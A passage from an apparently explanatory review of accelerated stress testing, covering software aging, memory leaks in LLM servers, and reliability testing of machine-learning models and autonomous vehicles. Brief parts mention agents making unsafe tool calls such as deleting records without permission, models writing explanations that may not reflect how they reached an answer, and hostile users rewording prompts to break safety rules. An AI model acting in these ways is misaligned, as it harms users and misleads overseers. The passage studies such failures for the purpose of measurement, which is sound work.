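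From these failures they predicted a mean life in normal use of 24 days with a lognormal distribution or 10 days with a Weibull, although the published Weibull parameters give a mean of 17 days. The two distributions fitted the failures under stress almost equally well.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues later reported new tests on a similar bookstore in *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing* (2014). The mildest stress was now about 3,800 times normal, and the predicted life was 88 days, with a 90% confidence interval of 62 to 125 days. That interval doesn't overlap with the one around the earlier figure of 24 days, which ran from 16 to 38 days.

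Most of the disagreement comes from the exponent in the inverse power law. If a leak fills a fixed amount of memory, the time to failure is that amount divided by the leak rate, so the exponent should be 1. The later tests gave 0.98, but the earlier ones gave 0.90 and 0.87. Over a 4,500-fold range, lowering the exponent by 0.1 shortens the predicted life by a factor of 2.3. The stressed levels spanned only about a factor of three, which was too narrow a range to estimate the exponent accurately enough for such a long extrapolation.

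A simpler calculation avoids the need to estimate an exponent. In the 2014 tests, the leak rate multiplied by the time to failure was about 113,000 kilobytes at every level. Dividing that by the normal leak rate gives an estimated 105 days to failure. This estimate still assumes that the normal leak rate holds for months, and the group had measured it for less than five days.

Zhao and colleagues checked their 88-day estimate with a computer simulation, which gave 87 days. The simulation mainly confirmed their arithmetic, because they had built in the server's memory limit and set the leak rate close to the one they had measured. A proper check would have required running the bookstore for about three months, preferably several times.

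The error matters little for scheduling restarts. The group assumed that a planned restart takes one minute and recovery from a crash takes five. With their later model, the recommended interval between restarts was 69 days, whereas with the 2011 version it was between about 5 and 13 days. Restarting every 10 days would cause around 37 minutes of downtime a year, compared with about 5 minutes at the longer interval. A bookstore can easily accept the extra half hour. The same error would be much more serious if someone used the prediction to promise that a system would run for three months without attention.

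### Faults that depend on timing

Stress can also expose faults that do not involve aging, such as data races. In a data race, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same data without coordinating, and at least one changes it. For example, both might read a counter at 10, add one, and write back 11, which loses one of the additions. The program works correctly unless these steps happen to overlap.

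Suppose each thread updates the counter ten times a second at random moments, and each update leaves a one-microsecond gap in which the other thread can interfere. The threads will collide about once every 5,000 seconds. At 100 updates a second each, they will collide about every 50 seconds. Ten times the load makes the failure occur a hundred times sooner, so the time to failure follows an inverse power law with an exponent of 2.

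Unlike a leak, a race has no effects that accumulate between collisions, so the hazard rate in this example is constant. The failure times would vary widely, and a tester would need far more failures than the Apache team did to estimate the mean equally well. Restarting the program on a schedule wouldn't make failures less frequent.

Qiu, Zheng, Trivedi and colleagues studied these faults in *Stress Testing With Influencing Factors to Accelerate Data Race Software Failures* (2019), following a 2017 paper on how influencing factors affect the time to failure. Trivedi presents the work as an example of accelerated life testing for software. Choosing the stress is harder with data races than with a leak, because a heavier load can also shift the timing so that two threads overlap less often. In *A comprehensive approach to optimal software rejuvenation* (2013), Zhao, Wang and colleagues regard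 this sensitivity to the environment, including what else is running at the same time, as a major difference between software and hardware faults.

### Which bugs respond to stress

Chan (2004), in *Accelerated stress testing for both hardware and software*, argues that both kinds of system contain marginal and degradable weaknesses, and that every failure except the explicit ones needs some stress to trigger it. Each system has a threshold beyond which it fails. A connector that loses contact only in extreme cold has a marginal weakness, as does a program that loses messages when too many arrive at once. A corroding joint and a program that leaks memory both have degradable weaknesses.

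Chan treated time itself as a kind of stress to cover gradual damage. This makes the classification neat and helps engineers look for weak points, but it cannot replace a stress–life relationship. A life test must keep the level of stress separate from the time to failure to predict one from the other. Chan also conceded that effective stress testing of software would need tools that did not yet exist.

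His explicit failures correspond roughly to what software engineers call Bohrbugs, which appear every time the same conditions recur. For example, a booking program that crashes whenever someone enters 29 February will crash as reliably on an idle machine as on a busy one. Memory pressure will not reveal the bug if the test never includes that date.

Running the program faster can still shorten the wait for a rare fatal input. If the fatal date appears once in a million bookings, a tester who sends bookings ten times as fast will usually reach it in a tenth of the time. This is only use-rate acceleration, and it requires the test to use the same mix of inputs that customers send. An engineer who knows or suspects which input is fatal can try it once instead of waiting for it to appear.

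A restart also helps tell the two sorts of bug apart. Trivedi recounts that researchers in the 1970s saw no point in keeping an identical copy of a program as a backup, since the copy would fail on the same workload. They proposed having different programmers write separate versions, which is expensive. Their reasoning is correct for the booking program, but if the failure came from accumulated errors or unlucky timing, the same program will probably work after a restart.

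### When developers repair the program during the test

Apache and the bookstore server ran the same code throughout each set of tests. Software under development changes as programmers repair faults, which violates an assumption of ordinary accelerated life testing. In *A Software Accelerated Life Testing Model*, Fujii, Dohi and colleagues (2010) addressed this problem for user acceptance testing, in which a customer tries contracted software before accepting it.

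One adaptation started from the non-homogeneous Poisson process, a standard model of reliability growth. In this model, fault discoveries are random events whose expected rate changes over time, usually falling as fewer faults remain. The adaptation added the idea of an accelerated life test to represent the customer's use of the software. An acceleration factor in such a model would mean that an hour of intensive testing uncovers as many faults as several hours of ordinary use.

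Fujii and colleagues also applied the model to web applications, using records of real faults from two stress tests run in parallel, one at a normal workload and one at a higher workload. Including the normal-load test is a sensible precaution because it gives a direct comparison. The main difficulty is that the same acceleration factor is applied to all faults. With a tenfold load, testers might find a data race a hundred times sooner and a leak ten times sooner, but a wrong tax rate no sooner if the number of distinct cases stays the same.

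### Finding leaks without more stress

Often the developer only wants to know whether a new version leaks memory and doesn't need a lifetime prediction. The traditional approach is to load the program heavily for hours and look for a rising trend in memory use. But a busy program may use more memory because it has more work to do, not because it leaks.

To distinguish overload from aging, one test design puts the program under stress, leaves it idle, and then restarts it. If memory use falls during the idle period, the cause was probably overload, but if it stays high until the restart, aging is more likely. *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024) credits this design to De Melo and colleagues. The 2024 study, which tested the OpenStack cloud-computing software, left out the idle phase because it was meant to track response times, and an idle system has none.

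Developers can also compare a new version with an older one they trust. Langner and Andrzejak (2013) proposed this as a way to catch aging soon after a programmer introduces it, with less need for dedicated stress tests. Matias, Andrzejak and colleagues automated the comparison in *A Systematic Differential Analysis for Fast and Robust Detection of Software Aging* (2014). Their method raises an alarm when the new version's memory use stays well above the older version's normal range for five measurements in a row, so growth that both versions share doesn't trigger an alarm.

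The researchers tried seven statistical techniques on a program that leaked a chosen share of its memory. In the hardest case, a light workload with the slowest leak, the best technique gave a stable alarm after 16 minutes under a constant load and about an hour under a varying one. They compare this with a test time of 2.5 hours in earlier research, which is encouraging but not a direct comparison because the earlier figure comes from different software. They also picked the best technique for each case after seeing the results of four-hour runs, whereas a developer would have to choose in advance.

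The trusted version in these experiments was the same program with its leak switched off. Real updates add features that may legitimately need more memory, which could cause false alarms. The method would also miss a leak already present in the older version. These limits are acceptable for routine checks during development, but the method can't predict how long either version will run.

### Aging in the software that serves language models

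Companies run language models on server programs that stay up for days or months, so these programs can age like any other. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, measured three setups: vLLM, a popular open-source server; an older version of vLLM inside Triton, Nvidia's general-purpose server; and a basic server without their optimisations. All three ran the same model for 36 hours, and the two vLLM setups ran at about 85% of their maximum throughput.

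All three setups leaked memory. Standalone vLLM leaked 1.8 kilobytes an hour, the basic server 31, and the Triton combination 157. Response times and error rates hardly changed, so users would have noticed almost nothing. At its measured rate, the Triton combination would leak only about 110 megabytes in a month.

The ranking depends on the unit of time. The basic server handled about 23,000 requests, compared with 280,000 for Triton, so it leaked roughly 50 bytes per request against Triton's 20. It is unclear whether requests are the right unit. Cotroneo and Cukic ran the basic server again at a much lower load and it still leaked, so heavy traffic was not the cause. If a leak depends mainly on hours of running, sending more requests will not bring the failure much sooner, and an Apache-style test would need a different stress. The researchers also did not run any server to failure, so they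 measured leak rates but not lifetimes.

*Heaps do lie* (Felardos, 2026) describes a vLLM server at the French AI company Mistral that leaked 400 megabytes of memory a minute during pre-release testing, about 150,000 times the rate of the Triton setup and enough to exhaust its memory within hours. The engineers at first could not reproduce the leak with a smaller model and fewer optimisations. It appeared only when they split each request between two servers and used a particular library to transfer data between them. The test traffic resembled ordinary production traffic, so exposing the leak depended more on the right configuration than on extra load.

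Standard memory-tracking tools showed nothing unusual because they monitored the heap, the area from which programs normally take memory, and the leak was outside it. Matias, Andrzejak and colleagues had recommended heap use as the better measure for slow leaks because it is less noisy than a process's total memory. At Mistral, however, only total memory kept rising. The engineers eventually traced the leak to a communication library that was intercepting the program's memory requests, and stopped it by changing one setting.

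## What counts as stress, time and failure for a machine-learning system?

Training a machine-learning model sets its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Using the model doesn't change them, so the millionth answer comes from the same model as the first. The server program around the model may leak memory, but the model itself doesn't wear out. To run an accelerated test on the model, an engineer has to decide what to raise instead of heat or voltage, what to count instead of hours, and which outputs are failures.

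*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) looks for an equivalent in AI systems of each standard type of acceleration. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends that list of equivalents to agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools.

### Ways to put a model under stress

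Use-rate acceleration applies unchanged to machine-learning systems. Hong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day instead of 20. If the model runs on a server, the tester sends more requests per hour.

In input-data acceleration, the tester makes inputs harder, for example by adding noise to photographs, or presents rare, hard inputs more often, such as pictures of identical twins for face recognition. Inputs can also be adversarial, meaning that they contain a small change calculated to cause a mistake. In *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, then counted its mistakes on adversarial images that two standard algorithms had altered to varying degrees. Pan and colleagues also count class imbalance as input-data acceleration, which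 means training a classifier on far more examples of some categories than of others.

Environment acceleration puts the system in conditions that its training data did not cover. A tester might take a self-driving car trained in sunshine and run it in fog. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest introducing faults in the tools and changing their data formats. For example, a tester could rename the date field in a booking system and check whether the agent still books the right day.

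In error injection, the tester puts a fault inside the system and watches how the rest responds. For *Reliability Modeling for Perception Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator to insert errors into the modules that detect objects and the one that works out the car's position. Errors in one module set off errors in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data worse. Pan, Hong and Xie classify error injection as a form of input-data acceleration, but Hong and colleagues list it separately. The separate category is clearer, because a fault inside the car can cause a failure even when the road and the camera image are normal.

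Another candidate for stress in language models is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, raised the temperature while sending models the same prompts many times.

### What to count instead of hours

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much a model has been used, because the model may sit idle all night. Hong and colleagues recommend counting calls to an algorithm and miles driven by a car. When the failure is a chatbot contradicting itself, the natural unit is the dialogue turn. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls for an agent. Faddi and colleagues used each misclassified image's position in the test sequence as its failure time, so a mistake on the fortieth image happened at time 40.

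The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, when the car leaves autonomous mode and a human takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed the reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo had driven some 2.7 million miles and Zoox less than 100,000. Zoox's rate was therefore about seven times as high, at 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles against Waymo's 0.083.

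A good unit of operating time has roughly the same chance of failure from one unit to the next. Miles are a reasonable choice for cars, though a mile of empty motorway is easier than a mile of city centre. Task-hours would be a bad choice for an agent that fails mainly when it calls a tool, because an agent that calls tools twice as often would fail about twice as often per hour, even if each call were equally safe.

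*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) suggests that time may mean little for generative AI and that testers should measure the overall error rate instead. The two approaches are equivalent when each call is a separate question and answer, because an error rate per call is a failure rate with calls as the unit of time. They differ when earlier steps affect later ones, as in a long conversation.

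### Failure has to be defined before the test

Zheng and colleagues point out that some self-driving studies define a failure as a disengagement and others as an error in the perception system. A car can misjudge the distance to a parked van without anyone taking over, and a cautious driver can take over when the car has made no mistake. Both definitions are useful, but they give different failure rates for the same drive.

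Failure is harder to define for agents. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and they note that an agent can also reach a correct answer after making unsafe tool calls. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or asks a human.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests in normal conditions and another 1,000 while the tester makes its tools time out. Wrong answers rise from 20 to 60, a factor of 3. Unsafe actions, such as deleting a record without permission, rise from 2 to 30, a factor of 15. Cases of unsound reasoning rise from 100 to 150, a factor of 1.5. The agent also declines 200 of the stressed requests and asks for help. If the tester counts those as failures along with the wrong answers, failures rise from 20 to 260, a factor of 13.

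Those numbers are invented, but Broadwater's results show a similar effect. He sent 90 prompts about safety and security to several language models 100 times each, with the temperature at zero, and had another model label every response. For two small models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, he calculated the expected number of failures per 100,000 calls under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
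|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful text, or failing to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma often failed to refuse when it should have, and GPT-OSS sometimes produced gibberish. GPT-OSS does better under every definition of failure, but its advantage ranges from about 2.5-fold to more than 11-fold. Someone who chose the definition after seeing these results could make the advantage look small or large.

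It also helps to define failure before testing, because the definition determines what data to record. A tester who saves only the final answers can't go back later and count unsafe tool calls. Unsound reasoning is even harder to count, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make up a fluent explanation after it answers, so counting unsound reasoning as failure partly measures the quality of the explanation.

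### The life of a model that doesn't change

If a model's weights are fixed, its "life" can only mean the number of calls until it next fails. If each call fails independently with probability p(s), where s is the stress level, then the probability that the first failure comes on call n is p(s) × (1 − p(s))ⁿ⁻¹. On average, the first failure comes after 1/p(s) calls.

The acceleration factor is then the ratio of the two waits:

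AF = [1/p(use)] / [1/p(s)] = p(s)/p(use).

If a model fails once in 50 calls on noisy inputs and once in 10,000 calls in normal use, its mean times to failure are 50 and 10,000 calls, so the acceleration factor is 200. The hazard ratio is also 200 because the hazard rate is constant; the two generally differ when it is not.

Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. If the factor were 200, collecting them would take 4,800 calls with noise, compared with 960,000 without. But the noisy test gives only p(s), which is 1 in 50 here. That is also compatible with a normal rate of 1 in 1,000, which would make the factor 20, or 1 in a million, which would make it 20,000.

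The tester can measure the normal rate directly, but after 960,000 normal calls she has that rate and no longer needs the factor. The factor would save work only if it also held for the next version of the model, which is a further assumption.

Otherwise she needs a law that links the failure rate to the amount of noise, as the Arrhenius law links reaction rates to temperature. Suppose she tests at several noise levels and finds that the failure rate falls by the same proportion with each step down in noise. If clean inputs are five steps below the level that gave a failure rate of 1 in 50, a 2.9-fold fall per step predicts a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 in normal use. A 2.5-fold fall predicts about 1 in 4,900, and a 3.3-fold fall predicts about 1 in 20,000. These predictions all assume that the pattern continues down to clean inputs. Hong and colleagues call modelling the acceleration factor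 the key step in using accelerated tests for AI, but they do not propose a formula for it.

Broadwater's temperature results show how unreliable such a factor can be. In a preliminary study of Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, a factor of about 1.4. In the main study, which used different prompts and temperatures up to 0.8, Gemma's rate hardly changed. GPT-OSS failed less often under the supposed stress, with its rate falling from about 8% to 3%, a factor of roughly 0.4. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which the added randomness may have helped it avoid.

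### Why more calls per hour add no information per call

Use-rate acceleration doesn't change p, the probability that a call fails. At one call per second, 10,000 calls take nearly three hours, and at ten per second they take 17 minutes. In both cases, a model that fails on average once in 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of not failing at all during the test. The estimate of p depends only on the number of calls and the number of failures, so making the same number of calls faster doesn't make the estimate more precise.

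Driving the car more each day also brings disengagements sooner. At Waymo's 2017–2019 rate of about one disengagement every 12,000 miles, the average wait would be 600 days at 20 miles a day and 60 days at 200. Hong and colleagues add the usual condition that everything else must be comparable. If the car reaches 200 miles by driving mostly on motorways at night, its chance of failing per mile has probably changed too. Similarly, a server that receives too many requests may start to time out, and the load then puts stress on the server as well as making it accumulate use faster.

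Sending the same prompt many times is another way to collect calls quickly, but it gives less information about other prompts. Suppose that 9 of 90 prompts always cause a failure and the other 81 never do. The average failure rate is 10%, but no prompt has a mean wait of ten calls, because nine fail on the first call and the rest never fail. Ten thousand more repetitions would confirm this pattern without showing whether a ninety-first prompt would fail. If users choose prompts at random from the same 90, the average wait is ten calls, so the derivation needs p to be an average over the operational profile.

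It also needs calls to be independent. Broadwater treats this as an approximation, since server conditions can affect many responses at once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) makes the same assumption for the same method and assumes that no memory carries over from one response to the next. In the Californian records, Pan and colleagues found that Cruise's monthly counts of disengagements varied about as much as independent events would. Waymo's counts had twice that variance and Pony AI's had three times. A tester who assumes independence in such cases will overestimate how precise her estimate is.

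### When it is true that software doesn't age

Hong and colleagues leave out aging acceleration because "software usually does not age". The model itself does not age if its weights stay fixed, no call affects a later one, and the mix of inputs stays the same. A classifier that labels each photograph separately can meet all three conditions.

A chatbot in a long conversation doesn't meet these conditions, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. Neither does an agent that stores notes between tasks, since one wrong note can cause mistakes for weeks. The program around the model can also age, as the leaking servers did.

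Hong and colleagues observe that a model's performance may also deteriorate after release as conditions change. For example, a face-recognition system trained on bare faces will fail more often once many people start wearing masks, so p(use) rises even though the weights stay the same. Running the system faster in a laboratory on photographs taken before the change would not reveal this, however many calls the tester made.

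### An experiment with unbalanced training data

In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) ran a stress experiment on two classification algorithms: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type often used for images. Both sorted pairs of genes into three classes, using either data based on the KEGG encyclopedia of genes or data from bone marrow cells.

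The stress was the mix of classes in the training data. The team used seven mixes. In one, the three classes were equal. In three, one class made up 98% and the others 1% each. In the other three, two classes made up 49.5% each and the third 1%. With two algorithms and two datasets, this gave 28 combinations. The team tested each on three kinds of test data: equal classes, the same mix as the training data, and roughly the reverse mix. They repeated everything three times, for 252 observations.

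They scored each class by its AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then fitted an equation to the average AUC over the three classes. For the bone marrow data, tested on equal classes, the equation gives these values:

| Training data | CNN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.81 | 0.95 |
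| 98% class 1 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 98% class 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 98% class 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Balanced training data generally gave the best results in the experiment, and XGBoost usually did better than the CNN. But the effect of imbalance depends on which class dominates. A 98% share of class 1 severely degrades the CNN's performance, while a 98% share of class 3 slightly improves it. A tester therefore can't place "98% imbalance" at a single point on a scale of stress, as they could with a voltage. Lian and colleagues suggest that examples from class 3 are more informative in these datasets.

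The class mix of the test data also mattered. For a CNN trained on data that were 98% class 3, the fitted AUC was 1.00 when the test data had the same mix, 0.86 when the classes were equal, and 0.74 when the mix was reversed. A developer who tested only on data with the training mix would conclude that the classifier was perfect.

The experiment measured the quality of rankings, not the time until failure, so it has no acceleration factor. Each training mix also produced a different model. The results therefore show how well a training method handles unbalanced data, which helps someone choose an algorithm, but they can't predict how often any of those models would fail in use.

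### Image corruptions as ladders of stress

Image researchers have come closer to the hardware practice of raising stress in steps. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), it applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression.

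Each kind of corruption has its own severity scale, so level 3 on one need not match level 3 on another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to align these scales. The researchers designed six new corruptions that imitate faults in sensors and data transmission. Before testing any model, they adjusted the levels on 500 images per dataset until standard measures of image similarity roughly matched those of the older benchmark. The new corruptions at level 5 were still often harsher than the old ones at the same level. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that the same nominal level may affect different models differently.

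The highest stress level in a test can be too severe to be useful. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object in the picture. When the object is hidden, a wrong answer is no more informative than the insulation failures at 361 kilovolts per millimetre that Escobar and Meeker excluded from their analysis.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a newer set of ladders for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It has 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven simple changes, such as turning the picture upside down. Its main results are based on nine of the 11 models tested. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but light glass blur, which shifts small patches of the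 image around, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest level.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks is a weak guide to how hard it is for a model. Their comparison of darkening with glass blur supports this, but it does not show that light glass blur causes more failures than heavy glass blur. Failures may still increase with the severity of a single type of corruption, as a stress–life relationship requires.

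These ladders are much better at finding weaknesses than at saving time. The nine models gave wrong answers to about 11.8% of the MMBench questions with clean images, so a tester doesn't need acceleration to observe failures. Light glass blur raised the error rate to 19.9%, an acceleration factor of 1.7, and severe darkening gave a factor of only 1.1. In the worst case for any model, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 45.5%, a factor of about 4.

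Corrupting an image is also a weak stress if the model hardly uses the image. Saxena and colleagues checked how much models relied on the images by removing them. On MMBench, average accuracy fell by about 47 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions that rely more on reasoning, the smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them. Averaged over all 133 settings, corruption raised that model's MMMU-Pro score by about half a point, which is fewer than three of the 532 questions and could easily be chance.

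## How can a test find rare failures quickly and still estimate their real rate?

If weather records show that one drive in 200 is foggy, a tester who makes half of her test drives foggy has made fog 100 times as common, and she can correct for that arithmetically when she estimates the real failure rate. She can't do the same when she blurs photographs, because she doesn't know how many sharp photographs a blurred one is equivalent to.

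In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then multiplies each result by a weight equal to the situation's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. If the probability of a foggy drive is 0.005 in real use and 0.5 in the test, the weight is 0.01. The weights convert test results into a prediction for use conditions, as the Arrhenius law does for a chip tested at high temperature. Calculating them requires no theory of how the system fails, but it requires an accurate operational profile, at least for the dangerous situations.

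### A worked example

Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 trials and causes a failure 10% of the time, and the system never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or ten million trials.

Now the tester makes the condition occur in half of the trials. Each trial with the condition has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,900 trials she should see about 95 failures, and her estimate is 95 × 0.0002/1,900, which is again 1 in 100,000.

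To see why 1,900 trials are enough, let p be the true failure rate, L the weight of a trial, and I a marker that equals 1 if the trial fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a relative standard error r, the number of trials is

n = (1/r²) × (E[I²L²]/p² − 1),

where E is the average over trials in the test. Here E[I²L²] is 0.05 × 0.0002² = 2 × 10⁻⁹ and p² is 10⁻¹⁰, so the bracket is 19. With r = 0.1, n is 1,900, about 5,300 times fewer trials than before.

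The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000 being accurate. If the condition occurs once in 5,000 trials instead, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more trials won't correct the error.

### A failure that the sampler never draws

Suppose a second condition occurs once in 50,000 trials and always causes a failure. The true failure rate is now 3 in 100,000. If the sampler never draws the second condition, the estimate is still 1 in 100,000, give or take 10%. Nothing in the results suggests a problem, and running more trials narrows the error bar without correcting the estimate.

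Importance sampling therefore requires that every failure possible in real use also be possible in the test. A tester can technically meet this requirement by drawing the other half of her trials from ordinary use, but the second condition would appear among those 950 trials in only about one test in 50. The other 49 tests would still give an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The test that included the condition would contain a failure with a weight of about 2 and give an estimate of roughly 1 in 1,000, about 35 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but a tester usually runs only one.

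Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It is hard to notice because a sampler that misses one kind of failure may still produce plenty of another.

### Cars that cut in

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used importance sampling to test how a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking responded when a slower car moved into its lane. They based the operational profile on 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing and fitted distributions to the other car's speed, its distance, and the time left before a collision.

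They then skewed the distributions towards tighter gaps. To find out how far to skew them, they simulated a batch of lane changes, shifted the distributions towards the ones that had ended badly, and repeated the process. This is called the cross-entropy method. The table gives the distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20% at 80% confidence:

| Event | Ordinary driving, in miles | Accelerated simulation, in miles | Ratio |
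|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Much of this saving comes from skipping the uneventful miles between lane changes, which accounts for a factor of about 170 in the case of conflicts. Importance sampling accounts for the remaining factor of 16, because it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364.

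The accelerated tests gave the same rates as ordinary simulation. This confirms the weighting but not the fitted distributions, because both kinds of simulation used the same ones. An exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the time-to-collision data almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential because it was simpler. A Pareto distribution makes extremely tight cut-ins, the ones that cause crashes, more common. The estimated crash rate may therefore depend heavily on which distribution is chosen, even though the data gave little basis for choosing. The predicted life of the springs in Escobar and Meeker's example depended heavily on a similar choice.

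### Whole drives in traffic

Three numbers describe a lane change, but a longer drive among several cars involves thousands of small decisions. The weight of the drive is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If the tester makes every car slightly more aggressive all the time, the weights vary so much that a few drives dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by letting the simulated traffic behave normally almost all the time. A neural network determines when a particular car makes a dangerous move, and with what probability. The team trained the network only on moments when a crash was a real possibility, because the rest of the data contained almost no information about crashes. In one training task, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

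Their basic experiment was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic, or 20,000 times as often. The team wanted to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The hostile traffic reduced the number of drives needed for this only 2,100-fold, from 190 million to 91,000, because its crashes had unequal weights. If every crash counted equally, about 30 would be enough, but the accelerated test needed about 290.

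As a check, the team also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic, and the rates of each type of crash agreed. They then drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding virtual traffic into its software. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests. The paper is known for these speed-ups of over 100,000 times, but they have less support than the simulation results because nobody could run 25 million track tests to check them.

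A high crash count during training can be misleading. In an alternative form of training, the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling. Crashes became much more common as training went on, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout but not, for example, the weather. If a car's sensors fail in heavy rain, the sampler never draws that failure and the estimate leaves it out, as with the second condition in the worked example.

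### Searching for the likeliest failure

A developer who only wants to find and fix weaknesses doesn't need the weights. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a learning algorithm chooses what happens around the system at each moment, and the simulator returns the probability of those events and whether the system has failed. The algorithm earns a higher reward for more likely events that lead to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that a run without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from failure, which guides the algorithm before it has found any failures.

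*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the best-known use of the method, on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation.

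None of this gives a failure rate. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) defines the goal as finding the single most probable sequence of events that ends in failure, whereas the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. Suppose the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion. The failure rate is also one in a billion if there are no others, but it is about 1 in 100,000 if there are 10,000 others about as likely. The search result is the same in both cases, so at best it gives a lower bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues had similarly objected that worst-case testing of cars finds weaknesses but ignores how often the worst case occurs.

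### Who sends the prompts?

Recordings of real traffic can supply an operational profile for a car. A language model's profile is much harder to write down, because it has to cover every request that people might send. Some of those people want the model to misbehave and will change their wording when an attempt fails.

*SCARCE* (2026) partly addresses this problem by making the share of hostile users an explicit assumption. Suppose a model breaks its safety rules in 1% of its replies to hostile users and one in a million of its replies to everyone else. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, the overall rate is about 11 in a million. If one in 100 is hostile, it is about 101 in a million. A tester who knows the share only to within a factor of ten therefore can't know the overall failure rate much more precisely than that, even with perfect measurements of the model.

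The choice of prompt is one source of chance in a test, and variation in a chatbot's answers to the same prompt is another. Most of the research treats the two separately.

### Prompts that almost never occur

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a random prompt would make a tiny language model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word). The models always chose the most likely next token, which left the prompt as the only source of chance. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, so they knew the exact probability of every prompt.

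Wu and Hilton ran the model on 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities of the target tokens, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They then gave each of four estimation methods a computing budget equal to about 65,500 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would rarely find one of these tokens in so few runs.

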